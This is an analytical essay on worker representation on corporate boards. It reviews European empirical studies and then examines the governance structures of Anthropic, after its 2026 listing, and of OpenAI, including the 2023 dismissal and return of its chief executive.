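In *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?* (2020), Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues used records of all workers, firms and boards in Norway from 2004 onwards, according to their column on the economics website VoxEU. They followed people who changed jobs. Companies with employee directors paid more and protected workers' earnings better when business was bad. But these companies were also larger and more unionised, and the advantage disappeared after the economists accounted for both differences, according to a summary published by the Cato Institute, a free-market American think tank. Blandhol and colleagues concluded that workers would not gain from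 a law requiring such seats.

That conclusion depends on whether employee directors help a union recruit members. If they do, comparing only companies with similar union membership removes part of the seats' own effect. The Norwegian study had no cut-off date like Germany's to separate the effect of board seats from that of union membership.

France is a useful test because relations between employers and unions are much more hostile there. A 2013 law required very large companies to have one employee director, or two if the board had 12 or more members. In 2015 parliament lowered the threshold from 5,000 employees in France to 1,000. *A Seat at the Table* (Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke, 2025) compared companies just above and below the new threshold. One version of the comparison used companies with 1,000 to 1,250 employees and companies with 750 to 999.

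Researchers found no clear effect of employee board seats on wages and no harm to company performance. The share of employees on fixed-term contracts, which had been about 5%, fell by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points in all but one version of the analysis. This is a real but modest gain, since most people prefer a permanent contract.

French companies with 1,000 employees also face stricter rules on collective dismissals under a 2002 law. Mina and colleagues tried to remove the effect of those rules by comparing the years before and after 2015, which works only if that effect stayed constant. Companies had until 2017 to appoint the new directors, and the data end in 2019, so the study provides little evidence about long-run effects.

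Another French study, *Labor empowerment in corporate boards* (Harnay, Manseri and Rebérioux, 2025), found that employee directors had no effect on performance, good or bad. It also found that they had limited access to board committees, where directors often do much of the detailed work, which may explain why performance hardly changed. CEET's *Démocratiser la gouvernance des entreprises* (2025), which combines data with interviews, likewise attributes employee directors' limited power to boards' working rules and to how employee and shareholder directors divide tasks.

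Studies of single companies could miss effects on a whole economy, for example if other employers copy the wages of codetermined companies. Jäger and Schoefer therefore also summarise research on ten major reforms, which used data from 14 European democracies from 1960 to 2019. The researchers compared each reforming country with a weighted mix of other countries. They found no significant effect on wage growth, the labour share, productivity growth or growth in GDP per person, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out moderate effects.

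### Why parity is harder to study

None of these studies covers a board on which employees hold half the seats. In Germany, that share depends on a company having more than 2,000 employees, and no cut-off date separates otherwise similar companies. Economists could compare companies just above and below 2,000, but headcount changes from year to year and may itself depend on codetermination, because employee representatives could keep a company above the threshold by preventing layoffs.

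Most parity companies are much larger than companies without parity, and size also affects wages, profits and share prices. Companies below the parity threshold often have boards with one-third employee seats, so comparing parity companies with them measures only the effect of the additional seats. Large companies without parity are also a poor comparison group, because many of their owners deliberately avoided it.

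The best-known estimate is also the least favourable to parity. Gorton and Schmid's *Capital, Labor, and The Firm* (2004) found that the stock market valued companies with parity boards 31% lower than companies with boards on which employees held one-third of the seats. An earlier version, *Class Struggle inside the Firm* (2000, revised 2002), put the discount at 26%.

In that version, they started with the 250 largest listed non-financial companies from 1989 to 1993 and measured each company's market value relative to the book value of its equity. Suppose a company with €1 billion of book equity would be worth €2 billion on the stock market with a one-third board. A 26% discount would reduce that to €1.48 billion.

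Because company size could distort the result, Gorton and Schmid first estimated how value varied with size, allowing almost any smooth curve, and then tested whether parity explained the remaining differences. The discount also appeared when they measured size by sales or by number of employees. But nearly all of the largest companies have parity, and few companies of similar size have a one-third board, so the result depends heavily on how well the estimated curve captures the effect of size.

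A lower share price doesn't show that a company produces less. Parity companies employed more people, so part of the shareholders' loss may have gone to employees. Shareholders seem to have responded by having the company borrow more, which commits cash to lenders and leaves less for employees to bargain over.

Estimates of codetermination's effect on productivity conflict, even between studies by the same economists. Gorton and Schmid report that Felix FitzRoy and Kornelius Kraft studied 68 companies in 1975 and 1983 and concluded in 1993 that codetermination had reduced productivity by almost 20%. Their later paper, *Co-determination, Efficiency and Productivity* (2005), followed companies over more years and found that parity codetermination had raised productivity.

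The later study deserves more weight because it uses data from several years, which make it easier to separate the law's effects from other changes in large companies. Researchers who compare only two years can easily confuse them. FitzRoy and Kraft still considered their period too short to capture long-term benefits, such as better training. That period also included two severe recessions, when keeping unneeded staff costs the most.

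### Job security in exchange for lower pay

Kim, Maug and Schneider (2018), in *Labor Representation in Governance as an Insurance Mechanism*, asked whether employees use parity to protect their jobs in bad times. Workers might accept lower pay if their employer promised not to dismiss them in a downturn. But shareholders have reason to break that promise once a downturn comes. Employees on the board can make the promise more credible.

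The economists used records on individual workplaces from 1990 to 2008. They looked at periods when other companies in the same industry cut many jobs, and compared parity companies with companies that had fewer or no employee seats. Parity companies protected white-collar and skilled blue-collar workers from layoffs, but not unskilled workers. Their skilled employees earned 3.3% less than similar employees elsewhere.

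A skilled employee who could earn €50,000 elsewhere would therefore give up €1,650 a year. If losing the job would cost that person a full year's pay, they would break even if the yearly risk of dismissal fell by 3.3 percentage points. Someone who especially fears unemployment might accept a smaller reduction in risk for the same pay cut.

The lower pay fits an exchange of wages for protection from layoffs better than a one-sided gain for employees. If employee representatives simply used their power to block layoffs, they would have no reason to accept lower wages in return. This evidence isn't conclusive, because parity companies may attract different workers or offer other benefits that make up for lower pay.

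Shareholders of parity companies neither gained nor lost on average over the whole business cycle, according to Ellul, an advisory editor of the journal that published the study by Kim, Maug and Schneider. These companies did worse in downturns and made up for it at other times. But the 2013 draft had reported a return on assets 1.6% to 1.8% lower on average, so the finding on profits changed between versions. Neither version found a significant average effect on market value.

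The difference between this result and Gorton and Schmid's discount probably has more to do with which companies each study compared and how it accounted for size than with the years each covered. Gorton and Schmid's five years included German reunification, one of the country's largest post-war economic shocks, and parity companies lose more value during shocks. But they found a discount of about the same size in every year, including 1989, before reunification had begun.

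Newer research is still inconclusive. Scarpino (2025) compared German companies where employees hold none, a third or half of the board seats, and found that codetermination was associated with stable, long-term conduct. These are correlations, and Scarpino considers the evidence on innovation tentative.

Researchers found no sign that companies registered later to avoid giving employees a third of board seats in Germany, or stayed just below the size thresholds to avoid the Finnish and French rules. But many large German companies have found ways to avoid parity, under which employees hold half the seats. Owners apparently object much more to employees holding half the seats than a third or less, even when the owners' side has the casting vote.

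### Why the average effects are small

Jäger and Schoefer offer three explanations for the small effects: employees have too few votes; many European workplaces already consult their staff informally; and unions, labour law and cooperative habits may already deal with the problems that board seats could solve. The Finnish interviews suggest a fourth explanation, that representatives use their seats mainly to exchange information.

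Employees' lack of voting power explains the wage results well. With a third of the seats, they cannot block anything the shareholders' representatives agree on, and German supervisory boards do not set wages anyway. Employees' bargaining power comes mostly from strikes and works councils, and companies without employee board seats can have both.

Voting power does not fully explain these findings. Kim and colleagues found protection against layoffs at companies with parity boards, where shareholders can still win every tie. The economist Jan Svejnar, cited by Gorton and Schmid, found that wages rose in steel after the 1951 reform but not in coal mining. Shareholders have no casting vote in either industry, and the same law gave employees the same board rights in both, so something else must have caused the difference.

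There is less support for the idea that existing institutions, such as works councils, made board seats redundant. If they did, the seats should have the largest effect where works councils are rare, but Jäger and colleagues found, if anything, the reverse. The estimated effect on the pay premium was 2.8% to 4.0% in industries where works councils were common and slightly negative elsewhere, although these estimates were imprecise. The two institutions may reinforce each other, since the same people often serve on both.

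Employee seats also had small effects in France, where labour relations are not friendly. This counts against the view that seats have small effects only because labour relations are already friendly. But French companies had to appoint only one or two employee directors, so employees may have had too few votes to make a larger difference.

Information explains the gains in productivity better than formal power does, because productivity rose in Finland even though employees gained little formal power. In a theoretical model by Lyon-Caen, a board chooses between a safe long-term project and a risky short-term one, and employee directors raise the company's value only if they know enough that others don't. The better the outside directors are, the more employee directors must know to be useful. In the model, adding employee directors helps up to a point, after which conflicts of interest outweigh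 the extra information.

### Would good companies choose it anyway?

In 1979 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling made an influential argument against codetermination. If employee seats made companies more productive, they argued, shareholders would offer them voluntarily and share the gains. Because shareholders almost never do, Jensen and Meckling concluded that the seats must be inefficient. They predicted that workers would start "eating it up", turning the company's assets into income for themselves. Investors would then withhold capital, and the country would become poorer.

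The German evidence does not support Jensen and Meckling's prediction about capital, at least for one-third boards. But they were worried about workers with real control, and one-third boards are a weak test of that because shareholders can always outvote the employee members. The discount that Gorton and Schmid found is more consistent with Jensen and Meckling's view.

The argument that companies would voluntarily adopt employee board seats if the seats were beneficial is incomplete, because shareholders care about their own part of the gains, not the total. Richard Freeman and Edward Lazear made this point in 1995. Suppose a company has €100 million to divide between shareholders and employees, and shareholders receive 80%, or €80 million. Employee seats raise the total to €110 million but reduce the shareholders' part to 70%, or €77 million. Shareholders would refuse the seats because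 they would lose €3 million, even though employees would gain €13 million.

David Levine and Laura Tyson gave another reason in 1990. Companies that involve their workers in decisions tend to pay more equally, so the first company to do so may lose its best-paid people to competitors. All companies might gain if they made the change together, but none wants to go first. Kim and colleagues doubt that this applies to Germany, where companies with parity boards already compete with many that are exempt.

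Addison and Schnabel (2009), in *Worker Directors*, observe that German parity has lasted remarkably well at home but has not attracted other countries. This is mixed evidence about how well parity works, because governments may have rejected it either because it works badly or because employers lobbied against it.

Some supporters no longer rely mainly on economic benefits. According to *Worker Participation and Social Democracy in France* (2026), a French government advisory body concluded in June 2026 that efficiency alone cannot justify more employee directors and that the question is also one of social democracy. That seems a fair reading of the evidence. If the seats cost little and change little on average, the case for or against them depends largely on whether employees should have a say in decisions that affect them.

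### When employees want different things

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann raised a different objection, most fully in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996). People can share control of a company easily if they want roughly the same thing. Investors mostly want higher returns, but employees differ in age, skill and place of work, so they may disagree about which plant to close or whether to seek higher pay or safer jobs. Hansmann pointed out that worker-owned companies do best where the owners have similar jobs, as in law firms.

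Budde, Dohmen and colleagues (2025), in *Worker Representatives*, studied works councils and found that electing blue-collar representatives reduced involuntary departures but did not change wages. Blue-collar representatives put more emphasis on job security than white-collar ones, so it matters which employees are elected.

Hansmann's critics can reply that German employees only have to agree on how to respond to management's proposals, not on a whole business strategy, because they don't run their companies. Shareholders can also want different things, as they did at Volkswagen. And disagreement among employees makes a deadlock less likely.

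The findings on job protection suggest that the main disadvantage falls on the employees who are left out. Kim and colleagues examined the employee representatives of parity companies in 2008 and found no unskilled blue-collar workers among those for whom they had the necessary data. Unskilled workers were also the group that parity did not protect from layoffs. The employee representatives could apparently agree well enough to protect the employees who elected them, but they mainly protected the kinds of workers who sat on the board.

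### People outside the company

Customers, neighbours and the general public have even less representation than unskilled workers. Employees might help them, because many live near the plant and hear about problems before directors do. But employees might also keep quiet about a danger if fixing it would lead to job losses.

Studies of environmental conduct offer weak evidence in favour of employee board seats. A policy brief from BELSPO, Belgium's federal science policy office, reports positive correlations between worker participation and companies' ecological transition, but says researchers have hardly explored the causes. Worker participation also covers much more than board seats. The correlations might arise because profitable companies find it easier both to consult their staff and to spend money on cleaner production.

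None of the studies of board seats discussed here measured product safety, accidents or harm to the public. The closest outcome is employees' health, which the earlier version of the Finnish study included among its measures of job quality. It found at most small improvements in these measures. Gorton and Schmid also mention a 1987 study of 64 companies in which share prices fluctuated less after the 1976 Act, which the researchers took as a sign of less risky investments. But risk to shareholders differs from risk to the public, since a product can earn steady profits while harming people who have no claim on the company.

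The effect of employee seats on safety would be difficult to measure even with good data. Employee representatives who pass on more information might increase the number of accidents a company records while reducing the number that happen. Serious accidents are also rare. Suppose 1% of companies have one each year, and employee seats halve that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need to observe about 4,700 companies with the seats for a year, and as many without them. Germany had 656 parity companies in 2022, so researchers would have to follow all of them for about seven years, along with an equally large comparison group. Such a comparison would not be feasible for disasters that occur once in several decades.

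## Anthropic: trustees elect most directors and founders hold most votes

Anthropic, which develops the AI system Claude, lets trustees elect most of its directors so that the board will consider the public as well as shareholders. None of the studies of employee seats measured whether outsiders can achieve that. Anthropic is also a harder case than Bosch or Zeiss because its outside investors expect a profit. It listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. That day Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asked who can say no when commercial pressure conflicts with the company's mission.

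Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders together control just over half of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Employees can settle at least one kind of dispute between the trust and the board.

### Five classes of shares

The table is based on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus the company filed on 26 October. The "general vote" covers everything shareholders decide together except the choice of the trust's four directors.

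| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires them |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
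| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Only "certain limited matters" |

Classes F and T consist of one share each. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that their powers should not be added together, because the founders hold a percentage of the votes while the trust has a right to particular seats. Together, they elect every director. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that their votes will generally not change any outcome.

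The largest outside investors have even less say. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article based on the final prospectus. Their Class N shares carry no general votes and become Class A shares only if someone unconnected to them buys the shares. The main financial owner of Bosch also cannot vote.

But Anthropic's founders own very valuable stakes in the company, whereas the people who vote at Bosch have almost no personal claim on its profits. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares. Each founder's shares were worth about $21 billion at the closing price on 20 November. Lichtenberg also put 846.8 million shares at about 5% of the company, which implies that the seven founders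 together own roughly 10%. They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. That would leave them with about 2% of the company, but they would keep 50.1% of the general vote because the Class F share's voting power does not fall when they give away stock or when Anthropic issues more.

### How the founders use their share

The founders decide by majority how to cast the Class F votes, so four of the seven are enough. If no majority forms, the Class F votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if Class A holders vote 60 to 40 for a board candidate and the founders have no majority, the Class F votes also split 60 to 40, and the candidate wins with 60% of the total. Public investors can therefore affect the outcome of the general vote only when the founders don't reach a majority.

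Class F lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders still at the company. If only three remained, two of them would be a majority and could together cast 50.1% of the votes. The founders include Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and chair of the board.

After Class F lapses, the Class A holders will elect the three directors whom the founders now choose. The board will also divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three years, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing. Many American companies once used such staggered boards to stop hostile takeovers. With seven directors, the groups would presumably have two, two and three members, so a buyer would need two annual elections to win four seats even without the trust. While the trust exists, a buyer of every public share could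 win at most three seats, and the trust's own share has no expiry date.

### How the trustees are chosen

The trust has five positions. Four trustees were in office when the company filed its prospectus:

| Trustee | Background |
|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah, chair | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank |
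| Ben Bernanke, since June 2026 | Former chair of the US Federal Reserve |
| Christopher Stubbs, since October 2026 | Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security |

Existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote. Trustees serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit, according to Zinner. The trust must notify the board's nominating and governance committee before it appoints a trustee, but Zinner describes this as notice, not a veto. If the present four trustees split 2 to 2 over a candidate, the fifth position stays empty.

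Trustees who pick their own colleagues do not depend on the founders or investors for reappointment. That avoids a problem with the neutral member in German coal and steel companies, who needs support from both sides for another term. But no outside group can vote out trustees who do the job badly, and a trustee who disagrees with the other three may find it hard to stay. One-year terms make this worse, since a trustee can lose the position within a year of a disagreement.

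Under the charter in force before the listing, Anthropic also had to warn the trust before taking certain steps, presumably to give the trust time to act through its directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which describes that charter, gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model and the transfer of a majority of the company's shares. Both involve giving up control of a model or of the company. Selling access to a new model is more common and may also be dangerous, but neither example obviously covers it.

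The trust cannot veto such a decision itself. Anthropic's filing expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI notes. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the German version of a Wall Street Journal article, therefore oversimplifies when it reports that the trust can stop company decisions. The trustees can advise the company and elect and remove directors. In German terms, the trust resembles the shareholders' meeting more than the supervisory board.

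### The designated seat

The trust can fill three of its four seats without anyone's approval. The fourth belongs to a "designated" director. When the trust nominates someone for this seat, or removes the designated director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse approval and send the decision to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report.

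This is the clearest known use of the Class E shares. A month before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described them as a planned tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Popular AI adds that employees vote on "specified protections", which suggests that they also vote on changes to some of the charter's governance rules. Employees do not ordinarily elect any director, so their role is much narrower than under German codetermination.

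The designated director's seat matters more than one in seven suggests. If the trust's three other directors want to delay a product and the three directors elected by the general vote want to release it, the designated director decides. The neutral member of a German steel company's board has a similar role, but the selection is more balanced because each side can block a candidate, so the two must negotiate. At Anthropic, only the trust can nominate, and the committee can object but has to persuade the employees to agree with it.

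A trust that expects to lose an employee vote, or wants to avoid one, will nominate someone the committee accepts. The designated director may then be closer to the founders than the trust's other directors are, even if no employee ever votes. The result of a vote is also hard to predict. Many employees of AI companies own stock and would gain from faster growth, but some joined Anthropic because of its concern with safety, and all of them work for managers who report to the founders.

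Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic qualifies because the trust controls most of the board seats, according to KSL. The trust's power over the board therefore legally allows a founder to sit on the committee that can challenge one of the trust's choices.

### Counting votes on a seven-seat board

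If every seat is filled and the trust's four directors vote together against the other three, the trust's directors win 4 to 3 without a tie-break. They are chosen without regard to ownership, whereas on a German parity board the shareholder side wins such a conflict through the chair's casting vote.

The trust lost its board majority when one seat became empty. Jay Kreps, whom the trust had elected, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by late October. Its three remaining directors were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis. The other three directors were the two Amodeis and the investor Yasmin Razavi, so a vote could end in a 3 to 3 tie.

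A tied motion normally fails under Delaware law, but the charter in force before the listing let the chief executive break ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. The table assumes that all directors in office attend and that the chief executive votes with the directors the trust did not elect.

| Board | Motion to delay a product, which the chief executive opposes | Motion to buy another company, which the chief executive supports: no tie-break | The same purchase, with the tie-break |
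|---|---|---|---|
| All seats filled, both groups united | Passes 4 to 3 | Fails 3 to 4 | Fails 3 to 4 |
| One trust seat vacant | Fails | Fails 3 to 3 | Passes |
| All seats filled, designated director votes with the chief executive | Fails 3 to 4 | Passes 4 to 3 | Passes 4 to 3 |

The tie-break helps the chief executive only when he wants a motion to pass, because a tie already defeats motions he opposes. With one trust seat vacant, the old rule therefore worked much like the German casting vote, except that it gave that power to the head of management. In Germany, management has no vote on the supervisory board.

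It is unclear whether the tie-break rule still applies. Anthropic adopted a new charter for the listing, and loops had expected the company to rewrite the old one again then. If the new charter has no such rule, a tied motion fails under the Delaware default.

Even then, a vacancy would hurt the trust's directors more than the others. Managers can release most products without a board vote, so a director who wants to stop a release has to get a motion passed. Four votes are enough to pass one, but a 3 to 3 tie leaves managers free to continue unless the decision needs the board's consent.

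Dario Amodei would have a conflict of interest in a vote to dismiss him as chief executive, and he could not have used the old tie-break. If he attended and voted against the motion, it would fail 3 to 3. If he left the meeting, the three directors elected by the trust would be a majority of the five present and could dismiss him.

The trust can end a deadlock by filling its empty seat, and it can replace a director who regularly votes with the founders. German shareholders normally need three-quarters of the votes cast to remove a supervisory board member early, so the trust has unusually strong control over its directors, except for the designated director. If the designated director's seat is empty, filling it may require an employee vote, which would prolong the deadlock.

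### From a shareholder override to founders and employees

The trust had a different weakness in its first years, when shareholders could override it by a supermajority. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the trust's designers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, presents this as a safeguard for investors. The required supermajority would increase as the company gained experience with the trust and developed more powerful technology.

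In late 2025, the charter let shareholders override the trust with either of two majorities:

- 85% of the voting stock.
- 75% of the founders' shares, 50% of the Series A preferred shares, which early investors held, and 75% of the other voting preferred shares.

Neither majority had to include the trustees. Only the second gave the founders a separate veto, letting those who held more than a quarter of the founders' shares block an override.

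By October 2026 the charter no longer contained the shareholder override. According to loops, converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent as well as supermajorities of several classes of shareholders. The strength of this protection also depended on a separate agreement governing the trust, which Anthropic had not published when loops wrote. Like many observers, loops presumed that this agreement still let a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. A voting agreement, also unpublished at the time, might have bound the trust to choose directors in certain ways.

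The listing then changed who could assemble a majority. The five classes of stock do not include preferred shares, so the second of the old majorities could not continue in its original form. If an 85% threshold applied to the new general vote, nobody could reach it without the founders, who hold 50.1% of the votes. The founders would also need about 70% of the Class A votes, which make up the other 49.9%.

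Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust under the present rule. The designated seat explains at least part of this. The founders' votes elect three directors, and if the committee and the employees reject everyone except a candidate the founders like, that person gives the founders a fourth vote. The trust still makes the nomination, so it could leave the seat empty, but it would then lose its majority because the board would have only six directors.

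A joint vote of Class F and Class E to change the trust's rights would be a much stronger power, and Mowshowitz's wording is broad enough to include it. If the two classes have this power, the four directors are secure against investors but not against founders and staff acting together. Founders and staff might well agree, because both would gain financially from releasing a product that the trust's directors wanted to delay. The people at risk from the product would have no vote.

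In Germany, employees have their own board seats, which the owners cannot take away. Anthropic's employees have few board rights of their own, but they can help decide whether its trustees or its founders prevail.

### Ben & Jerry's and the case for an exit

Fried and Reiter (2026) think it can be an advantage that somebody can overrule the trust. They compare the bodies that guard AI companies' missions with the independent board of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, according to Fortune (2026), which reported on their paper in June.

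When Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave an independent board in charge of the brand's social mission, while Unilever controlled finances and operations. The independent members could choose their own successors. The arrangement worked tolerably until 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Palestinian territories occupied by Israel. Unilever responded in 2022 by selling the Israeli business to a local company, which continued the sales. The independent board sued, and the parties settled that December.

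In 2024 the board sued again, accusing Unilever of suppressing its statements about the war in Gaza. Jerry Greenfield, one of the two founders, resigned in September 2025, saying the company had lost its independence. Neither side had an orderly way to end the arrangement, because Unilever could not simply abolish the board and the board could not take over the business.

Fried and Reiter see the same tension at Anthropic and at OpenAI, where a foundation appoints the board. They consider Anthropic's structure the better model, although the tension remains, because a supermajority of its investors can terminate the trust. This gives investors a way to end a permanent conflict without going to court, and may make them more willing to invest in the first place.

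The independent board of Ben & Jerry's had to persuade or sue an owner who controlled the business, while Anthropic's trust can elect a majority of the board that oversees the managers. The trust can therefore do much more good, but also more damage if its trustees are mistaken or quarrelsome. That risk strengthens the case for a way to remove them, particularly since they choose their own successors.

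Investors have the most reason to end the trust when it is doing what it was created for. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. Suppose delaying a new model costs shareholders a tenth of that, $130 million a week, and ending the trust would cost them $2 billion through lawsuits, bad publicity and departing staff. A delay of more than about 15 weeks would then cost them more than ending the trust. If revenue tripled and the other assumptions stayed the same, that limit would fall to about five weeks.

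The trustees would know this and might never ask for a longer delay. As with the German casting vote, a power to overrule can limit what people attempt even if nobody uses it. The calculation also supports the designers' idea of making the trust harder to override over time, because if the obstacle to removing it stayed the same every year, the trust would become weaker as the company grew.

Fried and Reiter wrote before the October filing, when the concern was investors. The founders now hold the majority of the general vote. They created the trust and say they care about its mission, so they may protect it from investors who want it gone. But they also run the company, and the trust exists partly to check their judgment. If founders and employees together can end the trust's powers, the option to do so, which made the model attractive to Fried and Reiter, has passed from investors to the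 people the trust is supposed to supervise.

### Are these the right trustees?

Critics also doubt that the trustees have the right expertise. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, and expects it to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. The current trustees' backgrounds lend some support to this doubt. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a group with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four trustees have plenty of experience in public policy and national security, but none built a career in AI safety research. Neither did Narasimhan or Liddell, the only members of the board's safety and risk committee in October.

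One can defend the choice on the grounds that trustees have to find directors who will ask the right questions and resist pressure, not judge for themselves whether a model is safe. Bernanke has more experience of resisting pressure than most engineers, and a physicist who has advised the government on dangerous technologies may be quick to learn. These arguments would be stronger if the directors had the technical knowledge that the trustees lack. If neither group has it, both depend on Anthropic's managers to tell them how dangerous a model is, and those managers work for the founders.

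The trustees could easily answer the criticism by filling the fifth position. Kahn (2026) predicted in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the listing would put increasing pressure on the company's unusual governance, so the trustees have reason to fill the position soon.

Anthropic generally answers doubts about the trust by saying that its trustees have no financial interest in the company and are independent enough to weigh the public's interests against the shareholders'. The designers' 2023 account called the trust a "modest experiment", a more cautious claim than some of its admirers make. In the filing, the company defends the founders' votes by describing the seven as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It says its provisions for the end of Class F and Class T keep flexibility if circumstances change. It declined to comment when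 Reuters asked about the plan.

Anthropic also argues that even if the trust's share fell into the wrong hands, directors would have to follow the charter's provisions on its public benefit purpose. As a public benefit corporation, its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Only shareholders can sue over the directors' duty to balance that purpose against other interests, but the listing has made this easier. Shareholders in a private company need 2% of the shares to sue, while for a listed company Delaware law also accepts a stake worth $2 million, or about 22,500 Anthropic shares at the price of 20 November. Winning would still be hard, because judges give directors wide discretion over how to balance these interests.

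### What the trust has changed so far

The trust has used its power to elect directors, for example by appointing Narasimhan in April 2026. That shows that the procedure works, but not that the board then decided anything differently, since a trust could elect four excellent directors who agreed with the founders about every product.

AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust Is Powerless* made a version of this criticism while shareholders could still override the trust. It argued that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything the stockholders disliked. Removing the override from the charter partly answers this objection, since investors no longer appear able to overrule the trust so easily. There is still no public example of the trust's directors stopping or changing a decision the founders wanted.

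The lack of an example is weak evidence that the trust has no influence. Boards meet in private, and managers who expect four directors to object may drop a plan before anyone votes, just as German employee representatives make concessions because they expect to lose a tie. But this only works if the trust has four directors. Narasimhan joined in April and Kreps left in May, so before the listing the trust apparently had its full majority for only a few weeks. For at least the next five months it had three directors on a board of six, under a charter that let the chief executive break ties. The trustees could have restored the majority by electing a fourth director. They may have been looking for the right person or waiting for the new charter, but trustees intent on using their majority would probably have filled the seat sooner.

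Anthropic will still face commercial pressure even though public investors cannot win a vote. About $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments, mostly for computing, falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, according to Zinner. Some investors are also suppliers, and those contracts give them rights that their shares do not. But the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, so it could probably afford a delay of some months if its directors insisted on one.

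A dispute over the company's main plan would be a real test of this structure. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic intends to use AI to build better AI and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. He also concludes that it will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. If the trust's directors decided this was too dangerous, they would have to vote against the founders. With all four seats filled and the designated director on their side, they would win 4 to 3. The founders and employees could then try to change the result by whatever means the new charter gives them.

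## OpenAI: a foundation appoints the board and employees hold power without seats

The directors whom Anthropic's trust elects have never publicly opposed the founders. At OpenAI, the nonprofit's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Microsoft and OpenAI's employees, who had no right to elect directors, forced the board to take him back within five days.

### Five days in November 2023

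OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise capital. The nonprofit's board controlled both. The nonprofit had no shareholders, and its directors owed their duties to its charitable purpose, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review. Usually only a charity's own directors or the state attorney general can sue to enforce such duties. Microsoft invested $10 billion in early 2023 but had no board seat.

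The board's six members were three outsiders and three executives: Altman; Greg Brockman, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. Sutskever and the outsiders had the four votes they needed. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples.

Former directors testified in 2026 at the trial of early funder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They said Altman had misled them, according to Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. The jury ruled against Musk on 18 May, but his case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, so the verdict does not settle whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman.

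The directors had the legal power to fire Altman. They lost because nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave and Microsoft promised them all jobs. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power, and Altman had once told an interviewer that losing its servers would effectively paralyse the company's work.

Employees had money at stake too, because they were about to sell some of their shares to outside investors. After the dismissal, investors began to pull out and considered valuing the shares at zero. Once Altman was back, the sale went ahead in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. That doesn't prove that employees acted for the money, because they may also have trusted Altman, resented a decision that nobody had explained to them, or felt pressure from colleagues.

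Most of the directors who had dismissed Altman then left the board, and people from government and the technology industry took their places. The law professor Jesse Fried told Gioino that the directors had "achieved the exact opposite of their mission, as they saw it".

In the earlier bargaining model, *F* is the loss from forcing a decision through against the employees. German employees raise *F* by striking, but they lose pay while they strike and usually want their old jobs back. OpenAI's employees could threaten to leave and do the same work for Microsoft the following week. They would have lost little by leaving, while OpenAI would have lost almost everything, so the board's legal right gave it very little power. Nobody found out whether Microsoft could have absorbed 770 people.

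### Would elected employees have saved Altman?

Suppose OpenAI's employees had elected directors in addition to the six. The table assumes that four of the six vote to dismiss Altman, and Altman, Brockman and all the employee directors vote against it.

| Employee directors | Size of board | Vote on the dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | Passes 4 to 2 |
| One | 7 | Passes 4 to 3 |
| Two | 8 | Ties 4 to 4 and fails |
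| Three | 9 | Fails 4 to 5 |
| Six | 12 | Fails 4 to 8 |

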